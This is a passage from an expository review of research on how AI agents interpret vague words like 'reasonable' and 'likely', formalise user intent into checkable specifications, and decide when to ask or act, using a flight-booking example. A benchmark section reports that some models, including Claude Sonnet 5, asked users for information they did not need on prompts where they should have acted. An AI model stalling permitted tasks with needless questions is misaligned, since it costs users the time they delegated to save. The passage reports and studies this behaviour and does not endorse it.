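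*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with 2,351 people in ten countries, using all 33 quantities and comparing medians. In nine countries, the reasonable quantity lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the items. In India it did so for only 30%. Other Indian answers were odd too, such as an "ideal" percentage of bullied schoolchildren that was higher than the average, so the survey may not have worked properly there. Counting ties also inflates the results. Without them, Lithuania's figure drops from 100% to 48.5%.

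The numbers behind this pattern vary by country, so an agent couldn't use the same one everywhere. The median German thought 48 hours was reasonable notice from a landlord, while the median American thought 24 hours was. Brazilians allowed a doctor to be 15 minutes late, while Lithuanians allowed 5. Tobia and colleagues don't treat these gaps as evidence of different national attitudes, because they recruited people differently in each country and had to translate the questions.

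In a 2021 experiment by Christopher Jaeger, 99 Americans judged whether someone had been negligent. Their judgments depended on whether 10% or 90% of other people would have taken a precaution, and not on whether the precaution cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. But when Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them based their judgments on the costs. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel later ran similar tests on language models and reported in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that some of them also gave common practice more weight than efficiency. An agent that weighs fares against expected annoyance may therefore choose sensibly but not use "reasonable" as most people do.

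Suppose people think that the average journey from the user's city to Lisbon takes 6 hours and that the ideal one takes 3. Tobia's results suggest that they would consider a time in between reasonable, perhaps 4 or 5 hours. The limit *t* may be higher, since someone who thinks that 3 hours of television a day is reasonable needn't think that 3½ is unreasonable. Tobia and colleagues note that they didn't study how far a quantity must be from the reasonable one to count as unreasonable. No participant gave all three numbers, so the experiments also don't show that an individual's idea of what is reasonable lies between that person's ideas of the average and the ideal.

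### Percentages for "likely"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Psychologists have since asked thousands of people to translate such words into numbers. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 of these studies, covering 52 expressions. Individuals differed a good deal, but the averages for most words were similar across populations. The main exception was "possible", which some people placed near 0% and others near 50%, so its average of about 37% is a poor guide to what any particular speaker means.

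Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared these averages with the answers of 19 language models. They gave each model eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but rated the words in between as more probable. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed most with one another on this word.

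The upward shift also brings the models' readings of "likely" and "unlikely" closer to exact opposites, whose percentages would add up to 100. The models' averages add up to about 96, and people's to 85. This consistency doesn't help a model understand people, who don't use the words as exact opposites. An agent that calls a missed connection "unlikely" may also leave its user overconfident about making the connection, because she will tend to take the word to mean a lower probability than the model does.

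Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and in a separate conversation asked what number the word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15, while four smaller models were off by more than 25. When the models had to explain their numbers, most gave more consistent answers across attempts, but the answers also differed more between models.

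All of this concerns words on their own, not attached to an event. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same word a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models took to be true. People do this too, but much less. A model that reads "likely" correctly in a test could therefore misread it in an email about a delayed flight.

### From "slightly" to "drastically"

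An agent often has to act on a vague word as well as interpret it. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did this in 6,620 runs. The model controlled how a group of architects divided their time among three tasks. Each request asked for more time on innovation and included one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The model answered with a percentage, and a program calculated the effect on a simulated business.

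In the simplest version, the request didn't mention how much time the architects already spent on innovation. With the model's randomness turned off, the ten words produced five different median answers:

- "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%;
- "moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly";
- the five stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%.

The model evidently distinguished weak words from strong ones, but it responded the same way to four different weak words. The test is a little unfair, because nobody can work out what "slightly more" means without knowing the current share. Tabach also didn't test a request without a word like "slightly", so 50% may be the model's usual response to any request for more.

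In the second version, the request stated the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach then measured how much of the variation in the model's answers each factor could explain on its own. The starting share scored 0.782 and the word 0.079, a ratio of about ten to one. (The two figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total.)

That ratio looks worse for the model than it is. A person who always added 5 points for "slightly" and 10 for "drastically" would never confuse the two words, but their final share would still depend mostly on where it started. The breakdown by starting share is more informative. When the architects began at 25% or less, the word explained 65.3% of the variation and the starting share 12.5%. For starting shares between 32% and 75%, the word explained only 6.5%. At 75%, the median answer was 80% for all ten words, even though there was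 room to go much higher.

When the share was already 89%, the model replied without changing any setting in 121 of 300 runs, usually explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%. It did this every time with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", and never with the five weakest words. This is defensible, since a share of 89% can't grow considerably. But the model also made no change in 29 of 30 runs with "dramatically", while with "drastically" it made no change in only two and otherwise raised the share to about 91%. A user would hardly expect the choice between those two words to determine whether the model changed the setting.

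Increasing the randomness made the answers more varied but didn't restore the differences between the weak words. The study tested only one model on one artificial task, and Tabach had no human answers to compare it with, so it can't show whether the model reads the words as the average person does. People might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" alike. The study does show that the same word can lead to very different actions, depending on circumstances that a user may not know about.

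### "Many" birds and an "early winter"

Two other studies did collect human answers. In *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025), 203 people used a slider to rate how accurately sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" described photographs containing between 2 and 100 objects. They gave 20,300 ratings of 1,089 images. As the number of objects rose, they rated "many" and "a lot of" as more accurate, and "few" and "a few" as less accurate. The number and size of the objects, the choice of word and differences between the participants together accounted for only about half of the variation in the ratings.

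Wong and colleagues tested five models that can process images in three ways. They calculated how probable each sentence was as the model's own description of the picture, asked the model to rate the sentence from 0 to 100, and had it pick the best sentence from a list. The highest correlation with human ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The more lasting lesson is that a model's answer depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the models gave ratings, they accepted "some" for almost any number of objects, but when they chose from a list, they became less likely to pick it as the number grew. Their ratings also clustered at the ends of the scale, whereas people used the middle.

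The same could happen with flights. A model might rate a 5-hour journey as perfectly reasonable, then leave it out when asked to list the reasonable flights. A designer who wants to know how an agent reads "reasonable" should therefore test the step in which it selects flights, rather than question the model separately.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game to cover a much wider range of concepts. One player sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number. For a target of 70, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each, recruited 708 people, and collected 40 guesses for every clue.

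The average guess of the best model in each family typically had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the average human guess. Correlation doesn't detect a constant error, since a model that put every clue ten points too high would still score 1. But the strongest models also came about as close to the target as people did. Models were worse at giving clues than at guessing. People guessing from clues by Qwen3 32B, a freely available model, missed by about 15 points, compared with 9 for clues written by other people. Having the model first consider how a listener would understand each possible clue reduced the error to about 12. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's are unlikely to be worse.

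Even a correct average can hide disagreement about what the scale measures. On a scale from cheap to expensive, some people may place an iPhone above a Toyota because they compare the iPhone with other phones and the Toyota with other cars. Similarly, a 5-hour journey could be long for a flight to Lisbon but short for a day's travel, and the average of those two readings might suit nobody.

The models' guesses also varied much less than people's. Where people place "early winter" anywhere from 60 to 80, a model may return 75 nearly every time. An agent that asked its model thirty times for the limit of "reasonable" and always got 5 hours might conclude that the limit was certain. Repeated answers measure only how consistent the model is, and travellers could still differ by hours.

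### How much do readers disagree about a rule?

Disagreement itself can be measured. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define the ambiguity of a rule by what happens when different people apply it to the same cases. If a share *p* of readers think that the rule permits a case, the case scores

4*p*(1 − *p*).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The rule's own score is the average over all the cases.

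The flight example again assumes that travellers' limits are spread evenly between 4 and 8 hours. Everyone accepts D and E and rejects A, so these three flights score 0. B and C both score 0.75, because 25% of travellers accept B and 75% accept C. "The journey must be reasonable" therefore scores 0.3 overall, while "at most 5 hours" scores 0. Adding a 6-hour flight, which half the travellers would accept, raises the first score to 0.42 even though the rule's wording hasn't changed. Scores are therefore useful only for comparing rules on the same cases, as Dong and colleagues stress.

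The measure also counts indecision. Dong and colleagues ask each reader whether the rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and they treat anyone who answers yes to both or no to both as undecided. A case scores 1 if every reader is undecided, even though they all gave the same answers. The total splits exactly into one part from individuals' indecision and another from differences between individuals. An agent needs to tell these apart because it can learn a limit its user already has, but not one she hasn't decided on.

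Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, from vague to exact, and had 30 people apply each one to 20 real controversies. Each group of 30 had equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. They then replaced the readers with a language model playing 30 invented characters. The two methods gave somewhat similar rankings of how ambiguous the policies were, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was matched the human results much less well. For a set of policies designed to sound clear but divide readers, or to sound vague but produce agreement, the direct ratings nearly reversed the human ranking.

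So a model that applies a rule to many cases in many roles can give a rough idea of how much people will disagree, but its opinion of the wording is of little use. A correlation of 0.48 on a single subject is also too weak to justify replacing human readers with models. Models also disagree with each other about rules. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Eleanor Clifford and others that different models applying the same written principles made matching decisions only 73% of the time.

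### The average speaker and this user

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the average speaker. Petridis and colleagues compared models with averages from old surveys, and *On the Same Wavelength?* and *VAQUUM* compared them with groups of strangers. Recent models match the average speaker fairly well, at least for single words and short clues. They usually get the order right, are less reliable about exact numbers, and understate how much people differ.

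Information about the average speaker is of limited help in predicting what one user means. Suppose a model had complete information about travellers' limits, which were spread evenly between 4 and 8 hours, but none about this user. Its best guess at her flight would be C, which is right for only half of those travellers. Better information about the population couldn't improve on this, because the model already has the exact distribution.

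None of these studies tests whether a model matches a particular user. *VAQUUM* comes closest on the human side, since it found that some people consistently rated the sentences higher than others did. *On the Same Wavelength?* leaves out the most relevant part of the game, because it treated each guess separately, while real players learn how their partners think over many rounds.

Methods that learn one user's weights from her choices are meant to fill this gap, but they need data from her. The same data would allow a direct test of how a model reads "reasonable". Researchers could ask each user to sort thirty journeys into reasonable and unreasonable ones, show the model twenty of her answers, and check whether it predicts her other ten better than the majority view of the other users does.

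## Checking that the formal version says what the user meant

Suppose the agent has turned "reasonable" into "at most 5 hours". A program can now prove that flight C meets this specification. The proof will be correct even if the user would never accept a 5-hour journey, because it doesn't establish that the specification matches the request.

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user informally wants into statements a program can check. As Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026), only the user can say whether such a statement is right, because only she knows what she meant.

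Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

Suppose the user wants [1, 3, 4]. A specification that only requires every number in the result to appear exactly once in the input is too loose, because it accepts [1, 3] and the empty list as well as [1, 3, 4]. A specification that requires ascending order is too strict, although the mistake doesn't show up with this input. It would reject [4, 3, 1], the correct result for [4, 2, 3, 2, 1]. A specification written for the other reading is both too strict and too loose, because it rejects [1, 3, 4] and accepts [1, 2, 3, 4].

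Even an expert's two-line specification can be too loose. Lahiri's own specification adds that every number appearing once in the input must be in the result, which excludes [1, 3] and the empty list. It still accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate, because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result.

(Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict and "complete" if it isn't too loose. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, use the two words the other way round.)

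### How often models get it wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had language models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification is too loose if it accepts the position of any 20, and too strict if it always requires a position, since the number may not be in the list.

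Each specification had 234 test cases on average. Some came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. For 77.8% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because they often broke the rules of the formal language. Newer models would presumably do better.

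Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write correct Python code for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly. Its specifications were often too loose, accepting things they should have rejected. It would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that the specifications accepted what they should. When the model judged its own specifications, it passed 49 of 191 wrong ones as correct.

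People make the same mistake. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) inspected a sample of specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In some cases, the people who wrote them had left out part of the description.

### Showing the user a case that divides the readings

The user may find it easier to judge an example than a specification. TiCoder, a system from *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), chooses the examples as follows:

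1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with an output.
3. The system runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the output is right.
5. It removes the candidates that contradict her answer, and repeats the process with another test.

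For "remove duplicates", the list [1, 2, 3] is a useless test because both readings leave it unchanged. The two readings give different results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. TiCoder scores a test by counting the candidates that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means either answer from the user will remove half the candidates, and a score of 0 means the candidates all pass or all fail.

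*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. Each programmer had to find the correct program among suggestions from GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Without TiCoder, they evaluated the code correctly 40% of the time. This rose to 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, it was 64%, not significantly better than 40%.

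One task shows why judging an answer was easier than supplying one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] agreed that it was right. Half of those who had to fill in the answer themselves wrote 3.

A single wrong answer removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test. In a larger experiment, they replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which TiCoder's first suggestion was right rose by about 46 percentage points, though real users would gain less.

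The 15 programmers were also working from someone else's request. The researchers had told them what each function should do, so every test had a right answer. The study shows that people can recognise a correct reading of someone else's clear request, but it didn't test how they would judge examples when they hadn't decided what they wanted.

### Giving the user a specification she can read

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, have the user check the specification itself. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up computers from a central machine called the controller. The specifications use a limited form of English with exact rules. For example, "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt" becomes

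move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt".

The added word "remote" matters because a request to copy a file from one path to another has three possible readings in Ansible: within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote programs that copied from the controller. A user who doesn't know Ansible can still read the formal version and see which machine it names.

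Once the user has approved the specification, a verifier compares it with the generated program. In a test with 1,260 programs, the verifier accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. But it accepted 49 of the 60 programs for the file-copying task, although all 60 were wrong. It accepted them because they would work if the controller happened to hold a file with the right contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions, so the user can still object to them.

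These figures measure how well the verifier works on specifications that Councilman and colleagues wrote by hand. They don't measure whether ordinary users would notice a wrong specification. Payment mandates that a user signs also depend on the user noticing such errors.

### Changing the right answer on purpose

Sometimes the user can supply a few correct examples but has no time to read specifications. Lahiri describes a way to test a specification against such examples before anyone writes a program. The specification should accept the correct output in each example. The tester then changes these outputs and counts how many changed versions the specification rejects.

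Take a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it with two conditions: every element of the result is in both lists, and the result has no repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], and the changed versions might come out like this:

| Result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], correct | accepts | accepts |
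| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's version catches only two of the four errors. The corrected version, which also requires every shared element to be in the result, catches all four. Expert reviewers had rated GPT-4's version "strong", so the method found a gap they had missed. But the method works only if the changed outputs resemble mistakes in real programs, and it can go wrong when a request has several right answers, because a changed output may be one of them.

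Examples can also catch errors while a model is still writing the specification. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) has a model write the top-level condition first, with its parts undefined, and then define them one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether the specification could still agree with the user's examples.

In one of their tasks, a bomb destroys all the walls in its row and column of a grid. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, but the user's example puts the bomb at row 1, column 1 of a single-cell grid. No later definition could make that position valid, so the solver reports the error at once.

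With GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, Expecto produced correct specifications for 103 of 164 short Python tasks and 59 of 127 contest problems. Writing each specification in one go produced 74 and 28. Much of the difference on the contest problems came from three examples per task, without which Expecto produced 40 correct specifications. A specification could count as correct even if it accepted nearly half of the wrong outputs.

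Expecto did far worse on real software. Lee and Heo tested it on 501 Java methods connected with known bugs, and its specification was correct for 42. For another 401, the specification accepted all the correct behaviour but was too loose to detect the bug. They acknowledge that a correct specification must agree with the examples, but that a specification can agree with them and still be wrong.

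### Writing the specification twice

Dai and colleagues try to do without both the user and her examples. Having a model write many specifications and choosing the most common one can fail, because models often repeat the same mistake. One task asks for the largest position at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote the correct specification five times and the same wrong one eight times. Choosing the most common specification would select the wrong one, which always allows −1. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it accepts −1 as well as the right answer, 1.

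Dai and colleagues make such repetition less likely by having the model write in two different formal languages:

1. The model drafts ten specifications in ordinary logical notation.
2. A program cuts the drafts into pieces and uses them as the vocabulary of two new languages. It cuts in different places, so that no draft has the same structure in both.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
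4. A solver compares them, and the system accepts a specification only if it is provably equivalent to one in the other language.

For a draft of the form "if P, then Q", one language might have the single building block "if P, then …", while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", P and Q. Both can express the draft, but the model has to assemble it differently in each. Dai and colleagues call such pairs contrapuntal languages, after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together.

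The method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, and by 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with the best of three simpler methods. These are relative gains, averaged over three model settings. On the strictest measure, only 44% to 69% of the accepted specifications were correct on HumanEval+, and 50% to 64% on LiveCodeBench.

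On HumanEval+, the accepted specifications that weren't too strict rejected 98.6% of buggy programs, while those from the best simpler method rejected 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against 78.3%. However, the system accepted a specification for only 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks. This is largely because the small models' drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks.

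Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a gap in the request. One task is to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The task description doesn't cover an empty second word. For that case, eight of the ten specifications in one language gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". Neither answer is a mistake, so the user has to choose.

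Amazon uses a similar idea in Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. The feature translates a chatbot's answers into logic and compares them with a company's rules. If translations of the same text disagree too much, it flags the text as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict.

### When the word is vague

In the online version of *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri describes the aim as making "vague human intent" precise. But "remove duplicates" is ambiguous rather than vague, as are the file-copying request and, in effect, the task with the empty word. The user can usually say which reading of an ambiguous request she wants, but she may never have chosen a limit for a vague word like "reasonable".

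*Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) summarises a related objection that Mauricio Castillo-Effen, an engineer at Lockheed, raised at a seminar in September 2025. He questioned whether formalisation is translation at all, since a translator assumes that the original already contains the necessary information. In his preliminary study, people and AI agents turned loose requirements for search-and-rescue drones into designs. The agents wrote well-formed specifications but settled details too early, and he calls their results "specifictions". The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable.

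"At most 5 hours" could easily misstate what the user meant by "reasonable", and comparing translations might not reveal the error. If a model turns "reasonable" into "at most 5 hours" in one language and "at most 300 minutes" in another, a solver will prove the two equivalent. Models vary less than people in how they read vague words, so this agreement may reflect only how the model tends to read the word. The check can also fail over differences that don't affect the booking. Limits of 5 and 6 hours aren't equivalent, but both select flight C. For a vague word, an agent would do better to compare the bookings that the translations lead to.

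Changing the output doesn't help much either. A 5-hour limit selects flight C, a 7-hour limit selects flight B, and each rejects the other four flights. Both limits therefore catch every change, and the method can't show which is correct until the user says which flight is right. If she says C, that rules out the 7-hour limit, but the method still can't distinguish a 5-hour limit from a 6-hour one, which could matter on her next trip.

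A method like TiCoder would ask her about a particular journey, such as one of 7 hours. If she says "no", it removes every candidate limit of 7 hours or more. But she may have meant only that 7 hours isn't clearly reasonable, as many people do when they reject a description of a borderline case. TiCoder's third answer, "undefined", is for inputs that make no sense, such as a negative number given to a square root function. An agent would also need to offer "borderline" as an answer, and to keep the limits on both sides of 7 hours if she chose it.

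By contrast, a user will easily understand a near-English specification such as "travel time: at most 5 hours", but may still have no idea whether it is right.

Most of the evidence therefore applies to the exact parts of the flight request. For instance, a specification that compares only the time of day with 14:00 would accept a flight landing at 11:00 on Friday, a day after the meeting. Showing the user that flight would expose the mistake, as would changing the date in a correct example. The success rates from programming tasks are a rough guide to how often such mistakes happen, though booking conditions are usually simpler than contest problems. These rates don't measure how well a model formalises "reasonable", because the researchers scored every specification against outputs they already knew were right.

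Separating the two kinds of condition before translating anything would therefore help. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for engineering documents. A language model first decides which requirements a program could formally verify, and the system translates only those. A booking agent could likewise formalise the landing time and mark the limit on travel time as undecided.

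If the user then approves "at most 5 hours", she may be making a decision instead of confirming one. The number alone gives her little basis for choosing, so the agent can help by adding that a 7-hour flight would save her €40 and a 3-hour one would cost €40 more.

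## When the agent should ask and when it should act

Every example or draft specification that the agent shows the user takes some of the time she hoped to save by delegating. But if the agent never asks, it may spend €80 more than necessary or book a journey she finds unbearable. There are two main rules for deciding when to ask. Under the first, the agent asks only if no single option is acceptable under every reading of the request that is still open. Under the second, it asks if the answer is worth more than the interruption.

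### One flight for every reading

The first rule applies the idea of a necessary winner. The agent asks while B, C and D are all available, but if B and C sell out, it books D without asking.

The agent has to ask what the user means by "reasonable" because she wanted the cheapest reasonable flight. If she had wanted any reasonable flight, the agent could have booked D at once, since D is reasonable on every reading.

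The agent could ask for her limit in hours. If it prefers a yes-or-no question, it should pick one that could settle the booking. If it asks "Would 5 hours be reasonable?" and she says no, only D is left. A yes to "Would 7 hours be reasonable?" would also settle it, because B would then be the cheapest option. A question about 6 hours could not settle the booking, since C would remain an option either way.

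This rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If B cost €188 and C cost €189, the agent would still have to interrupt her, even though the right answer could save her only €2 compared with D.

### What an answer is worth

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued that software should weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of consulting its user. One of his principles was to use "dialog to resolve key uncertainties". M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for the value of a question. In terms of costs, it is

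value of asking = expected cost of the best choice now − average expected cost of the best choice after the answer.

The agent asks if this value is greater than the cost of the interruption.

With the earlier assumptions (a €100 penalty for a flight that is too long, and all limits from 4 to 8 hours equally likely), the agent's best choice without asking is C, at an expected cost of €175. If it knew the limit exactly, it could do better:

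| Her limit | Probability | Best flight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to just under 5 hours | 25% | D | €190 |
| 5 to just under 7 hours | 50% | C | €150 |
| 7 to 8 hours | 25% | B | €110 |

The average cost is now €150, so asking about her limit is worth at most €25. If her time is worth €25 an hour, a two-minute exchange costs her less than €1, and the agent should ask. If she is asleep, or the fares may rise before she replies, asking could cost more than €25, and the agent should book C.

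Yes-or-no questions are worth less, and the one that gives the most information is worth the least. Information is measured here in bits, and a yes-or-no question gives one bit when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Information | Expected cost afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would 5 hours be reasonable? | 0.81 bits | €160 | €15 |
| Would 6 hours be reasonable? | 1 bit | €170 | €5 |
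| Would 7 hours be reasonable? | 0.81 bits | €165 | €10 |

An agent following the second rule would therefore ask about 5 hours first. If the user said yes, a second question about 7 hours would be worth about €13. If she said no, the agent would book D without asking another question.

All these values depend on the penalty. If the penalty for too long a journey were €200, the agent would book D by default, and knowing her limit would be worth €40. If the penalty stayed at €100 but B cost €188 and C cost €189, knowing her limit would be worth only €1. It is worth nothing when one flight is best at every limit, because no answer could change the booking.

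### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The example assumes for simplicity that all limits are equally likely. A designer who doesn't trust that assumption can use regret instead, which measures how much worse a choice is than the best choice for the user's actual limit. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In 2006, Craig Boutilier, one of the designers of CP-nets, and his colleagues developed methods that use this rule to make decisions and question users.

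| Flight | Limit under 5 hours | 5 to just under 7 | 7 to 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5 | €45 | €85 | €85 |
| B | €20 | €60 | €0 | **€60** |
| C | €60 | €0 | €40 | **€60** |
| D | €0 | €40 | €80 | €80 |
| E | €230 | €270 | €310 | €310 |

B and C tie on maximum regret. B would win on second-largest regret, €20 against €40, but C has the lower expected cost. Applying the rule still requires a figure for the penalty. If the penalty were more than €120, D would have the smallest maximum regret.

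The agent compares questions by the largest regret that could remain after the least helpful answer. Asking for the exact limit reduces this from €60 to zero. Each of the three yes-or-no questions reduces it to €40, so they tie under this rule. The agent could prefer the questions about 5 and 7 hours because one answer might end the conversation.

### When no flight fits

Suppose the user allows at most 4 hours and at most €150. No flight qualifies, and learning more about her preferences won't create one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, treat this as a separate case. Let Γ(*p*) be the set of options that are acceptable if the user's complete preferences are *p*. The agent should then:

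- **act** if some option belongs to Γ(*p*) for every *p* that fits what she has said;
- **ask** if every Γ(*p*) contains an option, but no option belongs to all of them;
- **relax** if her conditions leave nothing acceptable, by proposing the cheapest permitted change to them together with an option that the change allows.

In the original request, no flight belongs to Γ for every acceptable limit, so the agent should ask. In the impossible request, it could propose raising the budget to €190, which allows D, or raising the time limit to 5 hours, which allows C. It should offer her both unless it knows whether she would mind an extra hour more than an extra €40.

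Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 prompts about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment and matching members of two groups. The prompts come in pairs. Both prompts in a pair leave the same kind of thing open, but only one requires a question or a repair. Exact solvers determined the right step for each prompt and a fixed program checked the answers, so the scores don't rely on a language model's judgement.

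In one example, four residents rank four apartments:

| Resident | Apartments, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

The household wants the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is as good as possible. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is ranked last by someone. Suppose the prompt leaves out exactly one of resident 1's comparisons. If the missing comparison is between apartments 1 and 3, apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should act. If it is between apartments 1 and 2, which of the two wins depends on the answer, so the model should ask.

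A second pair of prompts gives the complete rankings but leaves open how to combine them. Apartment 4 has both the best total ranking and the most first places, so the model should act if those are the only two methods the household might use. If the household might also use the worst-ranking method, which selects apartment 1, the model should ask which method to use. It must not choose an apartment by majority vote among the three methods.

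The third pair concerns rent and commuting time. With a rent of at most 10,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, only apartment 3 qualifies. If the rent limit drops to 7,000, no apartment qualifies. The checker doesn't weigh rent against commuting time, so it accepts either raising the rent limit to 10,000 and taking apartment 3, or raising the commuting limit to 52 minutes and taking apartment 4.

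### Asking when there is no need

| Model | Right step | Both prompts in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 76.39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.54% | 70.37% |

GPT-6-Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on prompts where it should have acted. It got 14% of those prompts wrong, compared with less than 1% of the prompts that required a question or a repair. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on prompts where it should have acted.

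In one error, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for information it didn't need. A prompt about meeting times left out whether one participant preferred slot 3 or slot 4. With one answer, slot 2 was the best choice, and with the other, slots 2 and 4 tied. The model asked which slot the participant preferred, although slot 2 was a correct choice either way.

Unclear instructions seem to have caused many of these mistakes. Li and colleagues built a second set of 540 pairs in which a model could not infer the right step from selected surface features, such as the number of apartments or slots to choose from. GPT-6-Astra got both prompts right in 76.67% of these pairs, and in 98.33% when the instructions also spelled out what each kind of answer had to contain. The added text was the same for both prompts in a pair, so it couldn't reveal which one required a question. Most of the gain came from pairs with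 a missing preference, where the rate rose from 43.89% to 97.78%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved less, from 77.41% to 87.22% overall.

Choosing the right step also didn't guarantee a usable answer. GPT-6-Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests in the main set, but none of its answers passed the check for a repair and a resulting option. They all left the required option field empty or omitted it, and the original prompt hadn't clearly explained what belonged there. On a sample of 2,160 prompts from the main set, spelling out the requirements raised the share of fully correct answers from 50.79% to 94.40%.

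On that same sample, pair success rose from 85.74% to 89.17% with the clearer instructions, and to 95.19% when the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best option under each reading. A booking agent could similarly list the best flight for each limit before deciding whether to ask. But each prompt with a missing preference had exactly two ways to complete the ranking. For a word like "reasonable", somebody first has to choose the range of acceptable limits, such as 4 to 8 hours.

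### Training agents to ask useful questions

Developers can train agents to ask better questions by rewarding useful ones, but they have to decide what counts as useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose between them, while asking which airline she prefers would only reveal something about her.

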